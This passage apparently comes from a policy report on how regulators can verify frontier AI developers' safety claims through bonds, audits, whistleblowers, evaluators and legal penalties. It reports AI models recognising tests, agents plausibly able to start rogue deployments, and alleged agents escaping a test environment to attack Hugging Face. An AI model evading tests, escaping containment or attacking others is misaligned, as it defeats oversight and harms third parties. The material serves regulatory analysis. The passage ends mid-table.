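Insurance could cover the rest, but it may bring back the original problem. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, and expects equal numbers of each, would charge $660 million to cover a $12 billion bond. Both types would pay it and apply, so the regulator would learn nothing from the bond. If the insurer inspected each developer, it could charge the careful one $120 million and the careless one $1.2 billion, which is more than approval is worth. The insurer's inspection would then distinguish the two types, rather than the bond itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating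 Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have instead tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

Rare catastrophes need even larger bonds. If the chance of harm is 0.01% for a careful developer and 0.1% for a careless one, the bond has to be between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. No developer could post that much, and the money might not repair the damage anyway.

The regulator also has to trace the harm to a particular model. If it can do so only one time in five, the bond in the first example has to be above $50 billion instead of $10 billion. Careless developers may keep worse records. If investigators trace every harm caused by careful developers but only a tenth of those caused by careless ones, both types have a 1% chance of losing the bond, and no bond can separate them.

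### Developers who believe their own claims

Bonds deter developers that know they are careless, but an overconfident developer believes its model is safe and will accept a bond it should refuse. If its real chance of causing harm is 10% but it believes the chance is 0.1%, it will accept any bond below $1 trillion. The careful developer, which correctly estimates its own chance at 1%, will refuse any bond above $100 billion. A bond between those two amounts would therefore drive out the careful developer and keep the overconfident one.

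The regulator can't easily dismiss such confidence as dishonest, because experts disagree widely about AI's risks. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about the technology, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have called such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Guerreiro and colleagues analyse how this disagreement affects two kinds of tax. One charges developers for the damage their models turn out to cause. If developers can pay and agree with the regulator about the risks, this tax leads them to make the same choices as a regulator that counts everyone's losses. But an optimistic developer expects a smaller bill than the regulator does, so it releases too much. A developer that expects no damage ignores the tax.

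The other tax charges developers in advance for expected damage, using the regulator's estimate. This removes most of the problem, but developers also suffer some of the harm their models do to society, and optimistic developers underestimate how much they will suffer. The tax therefore has to be higher for optimists than for pessimists. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they will all claim to be worried to pay less. Their warnings would then be no more informative than reassurances under a rule that rewards reassurance.

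### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy that does not depend on what developers believe. In the first stage, the regulator permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise limits the model to a test group. In the second, it uses the test results to permit wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

They prove that this policy produces the best outcome, judged by society's beliefs about the risks. Developers in their model are never more pessimistic than the regulator, so each wants at least as many users as the limit allows. Confident and doubtful developers therefore run the same test, and the regulator doesn't need to tell them apart.

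The size of the test matters because test users can cause or suffer harm too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model to everyone would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and $400 billion in harm if it is not, and that the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance it is safe. Immediate release would lose $154 billion on average. Assume that benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users. Assume also that a test on 4% of the population always reveals whether the model is safe, while a test on 1% does so half the time.

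| Share of population in the test | Average loss during the test | Average gain from later release | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.54 billion | $3 billion | $1.46 billion gain |
| 4% | $6.16 billion | $6 billion | $0.16 billion loss |

The smaller test is better even though it often reveals nothing. A developer that expected no harm would rather release the model to everyone at once.

Without regulation, the developer's choice can be very far from society's. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assumed that harm affects the developer as much as it affects one household. With a million households, the developer then considers about a millionth of the harm it causes. Some developers limit a release without being told to, and the 2026 version cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. In the model, however, a developer left to itself generally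 tests on too many people.

Guerreiro and colleagues stress that their tests do not screen developers. The tests produce information that neither the developer nor the regulator had before, and the model does not consider that a developer might know about a fault and hide it. A careless developer could watch a small test group closely, fix problems by hand and stop after approval, so the regulator would have to supervise the test and keep checking after release.

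The policy also depends on being able to withdraw the model. If a release is irreversible, as it is when anyone can download the model's weights, the regulator can only permit or forbid it based on what it already believes. And harm from AI is not always proportional to the number of users, since a single escaped agent could do great damage during a small test.

The 2026 paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, does not claim that testing is always the best tool. It describes charges for actual damage as effective when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. It describes the European Union's rules, which include bans on some uses and supervised trials, as closer to its two-stage policy, and the American reliance on lawsuits as closer to a charge for damage.

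### Proposals for approving frontier models

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme for frontier AI, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures the developer had to continue.

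Accidents in American commercial aviation killed only two people between 2010 and the report's publication, despite more than ten million flights a year. Engineers know how to test a wing, but the report lists running reliable experiments among the main challenges for AI, along with writing a complete set of requirements and preventing developers from using unapproved models internally.

The bills circulating in Washington in late 2026 are less demanding. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Anthropic has drafted its own bill, according to Politico reporting summarized in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or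 shut down systems after an incident (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

| Proposal | Developer's main duty | Who can stop a model | If the government does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Get permission to train, then pass agreed experiments | The regulator | No release |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA access for 30 days, or 60 if extended | The government, if the developer has not followed NSA recommendations | Release goes ahead |
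| Anthropic's draft | Test models, report the findings and undergo independent evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security, after an incident | Release goes ahead |

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer that has not looked for dangers gets no permit, because it has no evidence to show. The same developer might benefit from its ignorance under Anthropic's draft, because the government could stop it only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators could uncover such a risk, but the developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on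 the outcome.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The FRONTIER Act would set requirements based on a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and they wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

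The Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade its developer to obey. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, because that attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A scheme that starts before training, like the one in *Certified Safe*, would at least let the regulator set security conditions for such tests.

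None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. An executive order of 2 June calls for agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early government access to models, and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

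If Congress does require approval, the rule for late reviews will matter a great deal. The American AI Security Act would let the developer deploy its model if the government missed the deadline. That would favour models that take a long time to examine, and a careless developer could slow the review by handing over disorganised records. The Food and Drug Administration once worked under a short deadline too. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, gave the agency only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials.

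## Audits, self-reports and whistleblowers

A regulator that checks only some claims can make the others more believable too, because developers don't know in advance which ones it will check. This idea builds on a 1979 model by the economist Robert Townsend, which he called costly state verification. In its best-known use, a lender can find out how a borrower's business is doing only by paying for an inspection. If inspections have to be predictable, the cheapest arrangement is an ordinary loan, in which the lender inspects only when the borrower says it cannot pay. Townsend added that random inspections can be cheaper still.

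A lender inspects borrowers who say they cannot repay, because a dishonest borrower would say the same. Similarly, a dishonest AI developer would claim that its model is safe, so a regulator should use its audits to check claims of safety and can largely trust admissions of danger.

### How often to audit

Suppose a developer gains g by falsely claiming that it ran the safety tests it promised. The regulator audits a share a of such claims. An audit exposes a false claim with probability d, and exposure costs the developer a penalty F. The lie is then worth g − adF on average, so it does not pay if

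a ≥ g/(dF)

If g is $200 million, d is 0.5 and F is $1 billion, the regulator has to audit 40% of claims. It can also believe the 60% it doesn't audit, if developers know the audit rate and cannot predict whom the regulator will audit.

The formula assumes that a developer keeps its gain after exposure. If the regulator also takes back the $200 million, it needs to audit only a third of claims. Mistaken accusations raise the necessary audit rate. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns an honest developer 10% of the time. Lying then raises an audited developer's chance of being condemned by only 40 percentage points, so the regulator has to audit half of all claims, and honest developers lose an average of $50 million each.

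Audits that deter lying look wasteful because they find few lies. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and exposing a lie is worth $100 million to the public. An audit then pays for itself only if at least 5% of claims are false. At an audit rate of 40%, nobody lies, so a legislature looking for savings will be tempted to cut the audit budget, and developers will start lying again. Fixing the audit rate by law protects the regulator from such cuts.

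Audits deter less as they become worse at finding lies. If d, the chance that an audit exposes a lie, falls to 25%, the regulator has to audit 80% of claims, and at 20% it has to audit all of them. Below 20%, even auditing every claim won't deter lying. Auditing every claim also fails when a lie is worth too much. If a false claim wins approval worth $2 billion, and an audit has a 50% chance of exposing it and the penalty is $1 billion, the expected penalty is only $500 million.

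Nobody has measured d for claims about a model's hidden properties, but it is probably low, because models can recognise tests. Repeating an audit helps only if the failures are independent. Three independent audits that each have a 10% chance of finding hidden misalignment have a 27% chance together, but if the model recognises all three as tests, the chance stays at 10%. A penalty above $2 billion would make up for this low chance of detection, but only against a developer that knows about the misalignment. A developer that has never looked for misalignment isn't lying when it says it has found none, so the regulator would do better to audit the developer's search for it.

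### Confession at a discount

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can save on enforcement by charging offenders who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. With an audit rate of 44%, a developer that has lied expects to lose $220 million, so it will prefer to confess if the penalty for confessing is $210 million. A developer can't gain by planning to lie and then confess, because $210 million is more than the lie was worth.

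Some developers will still have something to confess, for instance when executives discover that a team skipped its tests. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers come forward. The regulator then audits 44% of the other 80, so it does about 35 audits instead of 44 and can spend a quarter more on each. If this raises d from 50% to 55%, the minimum audit rate falls from 40% to 36%. Too generous a discount would undo the gain. If the penalty after confessing were only $50 million, a developer could lie, confess and keep $150 million.

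Self-reporting also depends on developers knowing what went wrong, and penalizing them for faults they know about gives them a reason not to look. Aviation deals with this by keeping the reporting of mistakes separate from punishment. American pilots who promptly report their own unintended errors to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a sanction. Kolt and colleagues expect AI developers' safety reports to improve both the developers' own risk management and the government's rules. That is a reason to give developers similar protection when they report near misses.

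### What insiders know

An employee may already know what an auditor would need months to find. The members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, knew they were not getting the chips they had asked for. In the audit example, if there is a 10% chance that an insider will expose a lie whether or not the regulator audits, the minimum audit rate falls from 40% to 22%. If the chance is 20%, the regulator needs no audits to deter that lie. Insiders can also tell auditors where to look. If tips raised d from 50% to 80%, auditing a quarter of claims would be enough even if no insider came forward with proof.

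Rewards can make whistleblowing worthwhile. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee who would lose $20 million in shares by reporting a lie might think the case has a 30% chance of success. A reward of 10% of a $1 billion penalty would then be worth $30 million on average, more than the employee would lose. If the law capped the penalty at $1 million, even a guaranteed 30% reward would be only $300,000. California's frontier AI law protects certain safety staff from retaliation when they report serious dangers, but it pays no reward. Rewards also attract weak tips and may tempt employees to delay reporting while the violation and the potential payment grow.

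Fear makes rewards for whistleblowers less effective. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. A regulator cannot tell from these statements who is right, but if staff believe Balesni, fewer will come forward, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. If the chance that an insider exposes a lie dropped from 10% to 2%, the minimum audit rate would rise from 22% to 37%.

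### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An audit deters nobody if the auditor does not report what it finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who sent their readings to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories to move to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

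Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they visited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly only under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

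The old auditors reported roughly one violation in eight. If an AI auditor had a 50% chance of finding a lie and reported the lies it found at the same rate, d would be about 6%, far below the 20% needed for even constant auditing to work.

Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also relied on measurements that a second engineer could repeat. A second auditor could recount a developer's chips or reread its access logs, but could not show by repeating a measurement that the first auditor had missed hidden misalignment.

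*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a 2018 study by the same researchers, found that more frequent inspections achieved little without more penalties. Inspectors visited a random group of Gujarat's factories more than twice as often as the others and cited them for more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. The average pollution from these factories did not fall significantly. In the formula, a had doubled but F was close to zero for most violations.

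### The dispute over private verifiers

Several American proposals would hand the auditing of AI developers to private firms. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the results they want, license private regulators and require developers to hire one. Under Dean Ball's voluntary version, which he calls private governance, a developer certified by an approved body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Supporters of both argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that competing specialists could keep their standards up to date.

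Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but he argues that it would then need the expertise that private firms were meant to supply because the government lacked it.

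Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a careless developer has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to examine developers closely and keep monitoring them after the policy begins. American car insurers fund crash-safety ratings for this reason. Weil concedes that the argument fails for extreme catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer as well. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and leave the largest risks under public oversight.

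Insurers would first have to solve the problem that regulators face. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that cannot see how their business customers govern AI systems, or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers never developed a way to verify such controls. Compulsory cover might give insurers enough bargaining power to demand access.

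Another remedy is to change how the government pays verifiers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment schemes in a model where developers can see how thorough their verifier is before deciding how safely to behave. One scheme pays verifiers a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the bounty is $5 million and thorough work costs $1 million more per developer than lazy work. Developers behave safely when their verifier is thorough, so a thorough verifier earns no bounty and loses $1 million per developer. A lazy verifier also earns no bounty but avoids the extra cost, so every verifier becomes lazy.

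Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying verifiers every time, unless someone discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of $5 million, a thorough verifier makes $4 million. A lazy one, facing developers that cut corners, makes less on average if more than 20% of its failures are discovered. The government therefore has to find at least some failures, as the engineers in Gujarat did, and Bova and colleagues stress that it must keep a strong ability of its own to monitor the market. But recognising a failure after an accident takes less expertise than judging every model beforehand, so Weil's objection to licensing applies less strongly. The 2023 result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has tried the scheme on AI developers.

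The Gujarat experiment supports Weil's view that whoever chooses and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports. It also suggests a cheaper remedy than insurance. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund to select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million.

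American legislators have so far mostly left the choice to developers. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier that also reports to federal overseers. OpenAI backs the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that the rules should also require companies to fix the faults testers find.

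### What outsiders could see in late 2026

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has a narrow remit and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

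METR had already shown that it would publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other weaknesses, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

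A longer, separate METR study, which began before the embedded programme, tested one of Anthropic's published accounts against internal data. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined the company's records and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

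This finding is relevant to Anthropic's promise to delay development, which can be triggered in part by a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has met this condition, because METR cautions that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks. But outsiders have now gathered evidence about the pace of progress, which Anthropic used to assess alone.

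The public has to take much of that evidence on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. A regulator with the power to read the full report in confidence could check the reasoning without revealing the confidential information to other developers.

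OpenAI's programme, which began in November, is narrower. thezvi describes the terms for Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, which has placed six people in the company for four months. They will examine, for example, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers can at least draw conclusions from the refusal.

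Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the assessors' access too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval. This defeats much of the purpose of talking to insiders, because the employees with the most to report are the least likely to speak if OpenAI will be told. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

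Time limits also reduce an evaluator's chance of finding a fault. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says they often need at least 20. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but a regulator should see the finding before deciding on a release.

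None of these arrangements has the separation between auditor and audited that worked in Gujarat. Developers choose their evaluators, and Anthropic also pays one of them, Accenture, a consulting firm that helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses. More than 100 AI researchers wrote in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture does not seem to meet that standard. Anthropic says that pooled or government money should fund evaluators in the long term. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that needing access to their models encourages it to stay on cordial terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees.

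The White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, and a company could claim to have complied by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow task. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord.

Law can make audits harder to avoid. Illinois's SB 315, for example, provides for annual audits of developers. Annual audits suit claims that can be checked against lasting records, such as how many people worked on safety or whether the company ran the tests in its framework. They are too slow to inform the decision to release a model. A developer can train, release and replace a model between two audits, so the regulator may learn of a skipped test only after the model is out of use.

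The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer, fine it for false or incomplete answers, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A precise request leaves less room for selective disclosure than a general duty to publish. If the Commission asks for every result of a named test, a developer that sends only the favourable ones breaks the law, even though publishing only those may be legal. But officials have to know which test to ask about, and may need an evaluator or an employee to tell them.

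### Which claims become checkable

| Claim | Embedded evaluator | Annual audit | Commission request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights are secure | Can test the controls, if its remit covers security | Can inspect controls and access logs | Can obtain descriptions and logs |
| The company spends enough on safety | Can compare budgets with what staff receive | Can add up a year's spending | Can obtain the budgets |
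| The company will pause under stated conditions | Can see whether the conditions are close | Can establish afterwards whether they arose | Can obtain the reasons for a decision |
| The model has no hidden misalignment | Can judge how well the company searched | Can confirm that promised tests took place | Can obtain results or order an evaluation |
| The company intends to put safety first | Can compare public statements with internal debate | Can compare them with past decisions | Can obtain minutes, if they exist |

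The table shows what each arrangement could cover if the auditor were honest and had a broad remit. The 2026 arrangements do not guarantee these conditions. The accord has no column because it lets the company decide the auditor's task.

Audits help most with claims about security and effort, because these leave records that a second auditor can check, although no records could show whether OpenAI kept a promise as loosely defined as its 20% commitment. Audits help less with conditional promises to pause. METR's work on acceleration suggests that an evaluator can report that the condition has been met, but nobody can audit a pause that has not happened yet.

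Claims about hidden misalignment remain the hardest to check, even with deep access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developers' permission, but not to make those deployments robust. A regulator can use that judgement to decide which safeguards to require, but not to confirm that any particular model is free of hidden aims.

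## Legal penalties for false safety claims

If the law punishes false statements, a developer that makes a false safety claim risks a penalty even if nobody can check the claim yet, because a leak, an accident or a lawsuit may later reveal the truth. The regulator can therefore learn more from the developer's claims than it could if false ones went unpunished. But the expected penalty has to be large enough to influence what the developer says, and a court has to be able to tell what the developer claimed.

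### Why penalties shrink exaggeration without ending it

Navin Kartik's 2009 economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the cases between cheap talk and hard evidence. In its model, a sender can lie, but each further exaggeration costs more than the last. Audits have this effect if they catch a fixed share of lies and the fine rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie.

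In the earlier cheap-talk example, a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, the regulator matches its leniency to that number, and the developer wants b more leniency than the regulator does. When b is 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from claims that carry no penalty. The example can also include a penalty equal to k times the square of the exaggeration. If k is 1, overstating safety by 0.1 hurts the developer as much as getting 0.1 more or less leniency than it wants.

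Even with the penalty, developers don't report honestly. If the regulator believed every claim, a developer that overstated its model's safety by 0.01 would incur a penalty of 0.0001 and gain about 0.005 from the extra leniency. Every developer therefore exaggerates, and the regulator learns to discount their claims. For example, a developer whose model has a true safety level of 0.50 claims 0.74, and the regulator correctly infers 0.50. If the developer claimed 0.50, the regulator would infer 0.28.

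For all but the safest models, the true safety s behind a claim m is

s = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b))

The exaggeration, m − s, grows with m but never exceeds b/k, which is 0.25 here. A regulator that knew b and k could use the formula to recover the truth from the claim.

The formula stops working near the top of the scale because no claim can exceed 1. Developers with models above 0.66 all claim 1, and the regulator treats all their models as 0.83. Kartik proves that a larger penalty shrinks this group but never removes it. The table shows the results when b is 0.25.

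| Penalty (k) | Models whose claims reveal their safety | Largest exaggeration among them | Models that all make the same claim | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | All | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | Below 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1 | 0.032 |
| 1 | Below 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 4 | Below 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.90 to 1 | Under 0.001 |

Small penalties achieve less when a developer wants full permission however unsafe its model is (b = 1). The regulator then learns nothing from claims unless k is above 0.75. Even when k is 1, the regulator can identify only the least safe 9% of models from their developers' claims.

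Courts can't apply such a finely graded penalty, because nobody can measure how far a claim of "robust monitoring" is from the truth. But the model gives regulators a reason to discount safety claims even when false ones are penalized, and to treat the strongest claims as the least informative.

### Punishing only the developers that promised

A legislature could punish all developers that work unsafely or only those that break safety promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model of a race between developers. Precautions require money and time. In the paper's main example, a developer that skips them works 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

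If the risk of disaster is below 33%, the developers do better on average when both skip precautions. If it is above 78%, they take precautions without any rule. Between those levels, both would gain if both took precautions, but competition leads them to skip them. Punishing all unsafe work helps in this middle range, but strong punishment also discourages risk-taking below 33%, which is a loss in the model.

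Han and colleagues therefore let developers commit to precautions voluntarily. The commitment binds only if both sides join, and the penalty slows down only developers that join and then cheat. In the middle range, a developer gains little by declining to join, because its rival then skips precautions too. Developers therefore mostly take precautions where the race is dangerous and remain free to take risks where it is not. Some cheating persists if the cheated developer has to slow itself down as much as it slows the cheat.

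In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If outsiders could die, society would want precautions at risks far below 33%. The model also assumes that someone can see who cheated, but a regulator that cannot verify safety claims may be unable to tell a developer that signs and cheats from one that signs and complies.

### What the law forbids

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether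 they follow their own safety frameworks.

SB 53 excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An overconfident developer may sincerely say that a danger does not exist without ever having looked for it, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable. The law can therefore penalize developers that believe their own false claims and so would not be deterred by a bond. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

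Fortune (2026) reported in February on an early dispute over the law, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The framework called for special protection against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A developer that writes an ambiguous rule may later find it easier to argue that it believed it was complying.

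California's older Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. The state doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to deceive the public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can order the company to stop and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. Its definition of deception may miss false claims that matter mainly to regulators. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care how its developer isolates experimental models, so a false statement about that could mislead a regulator without being legally deceptive.

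### Facts, promises, opinions and sales talk

Penalties work best on claims that a developer's records can show to be true or false, such as a claim that it ran a particular test before release.

Under California law, a broken promise is deceit only if the person who made it never intended to keep it. To win a fraud case over OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, someone would need evidence, such as internal messages from July 2023, that the company did not intend to keep the pledge when it made it. SB 53 is stricter about published safety frameworks, because a large developer can be penalized simply for failing to follow its own. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

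Anthropic's judgement that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models is an opinion. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion may still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that called its product lawful after its own lawyers had warned otherwise could be liable. A developer might mislead in the same way by calling misalignment unlikely without mentioning that its main test had failed. Securities law does not govern every safety claim, but regulators assessing other claims could also ask what the developer had done to form its opinion.

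Courts also tolerate puffery, which is sales talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery. "Every agent is under constant oversight" is closer to a factual claim, because one unsupervised agent would disprove it. A phrase like "robust monitoring" falls in between, because records can show whether monitoring took place, but whether it was robust is a matter of judgement.

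Of the five kinds of claim described at the start, claims about security and effort often involve facts. Conditional pauses are promises, and claims about hidden misalignment are usually opinions. Statements of intent may be promises, opinions or sales talk. Legal penalties are therefore weakest for the claims that regulators most need help judging, unless the developer attaches a checkable fact to its claim.

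### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The case arose from a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the state, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the company for about two and a half days. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

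The state calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading. The table sets each beside the allegations that bear on it most directly.

| Assurance, as the state describes it | Facts the state alleges |
|---|---|
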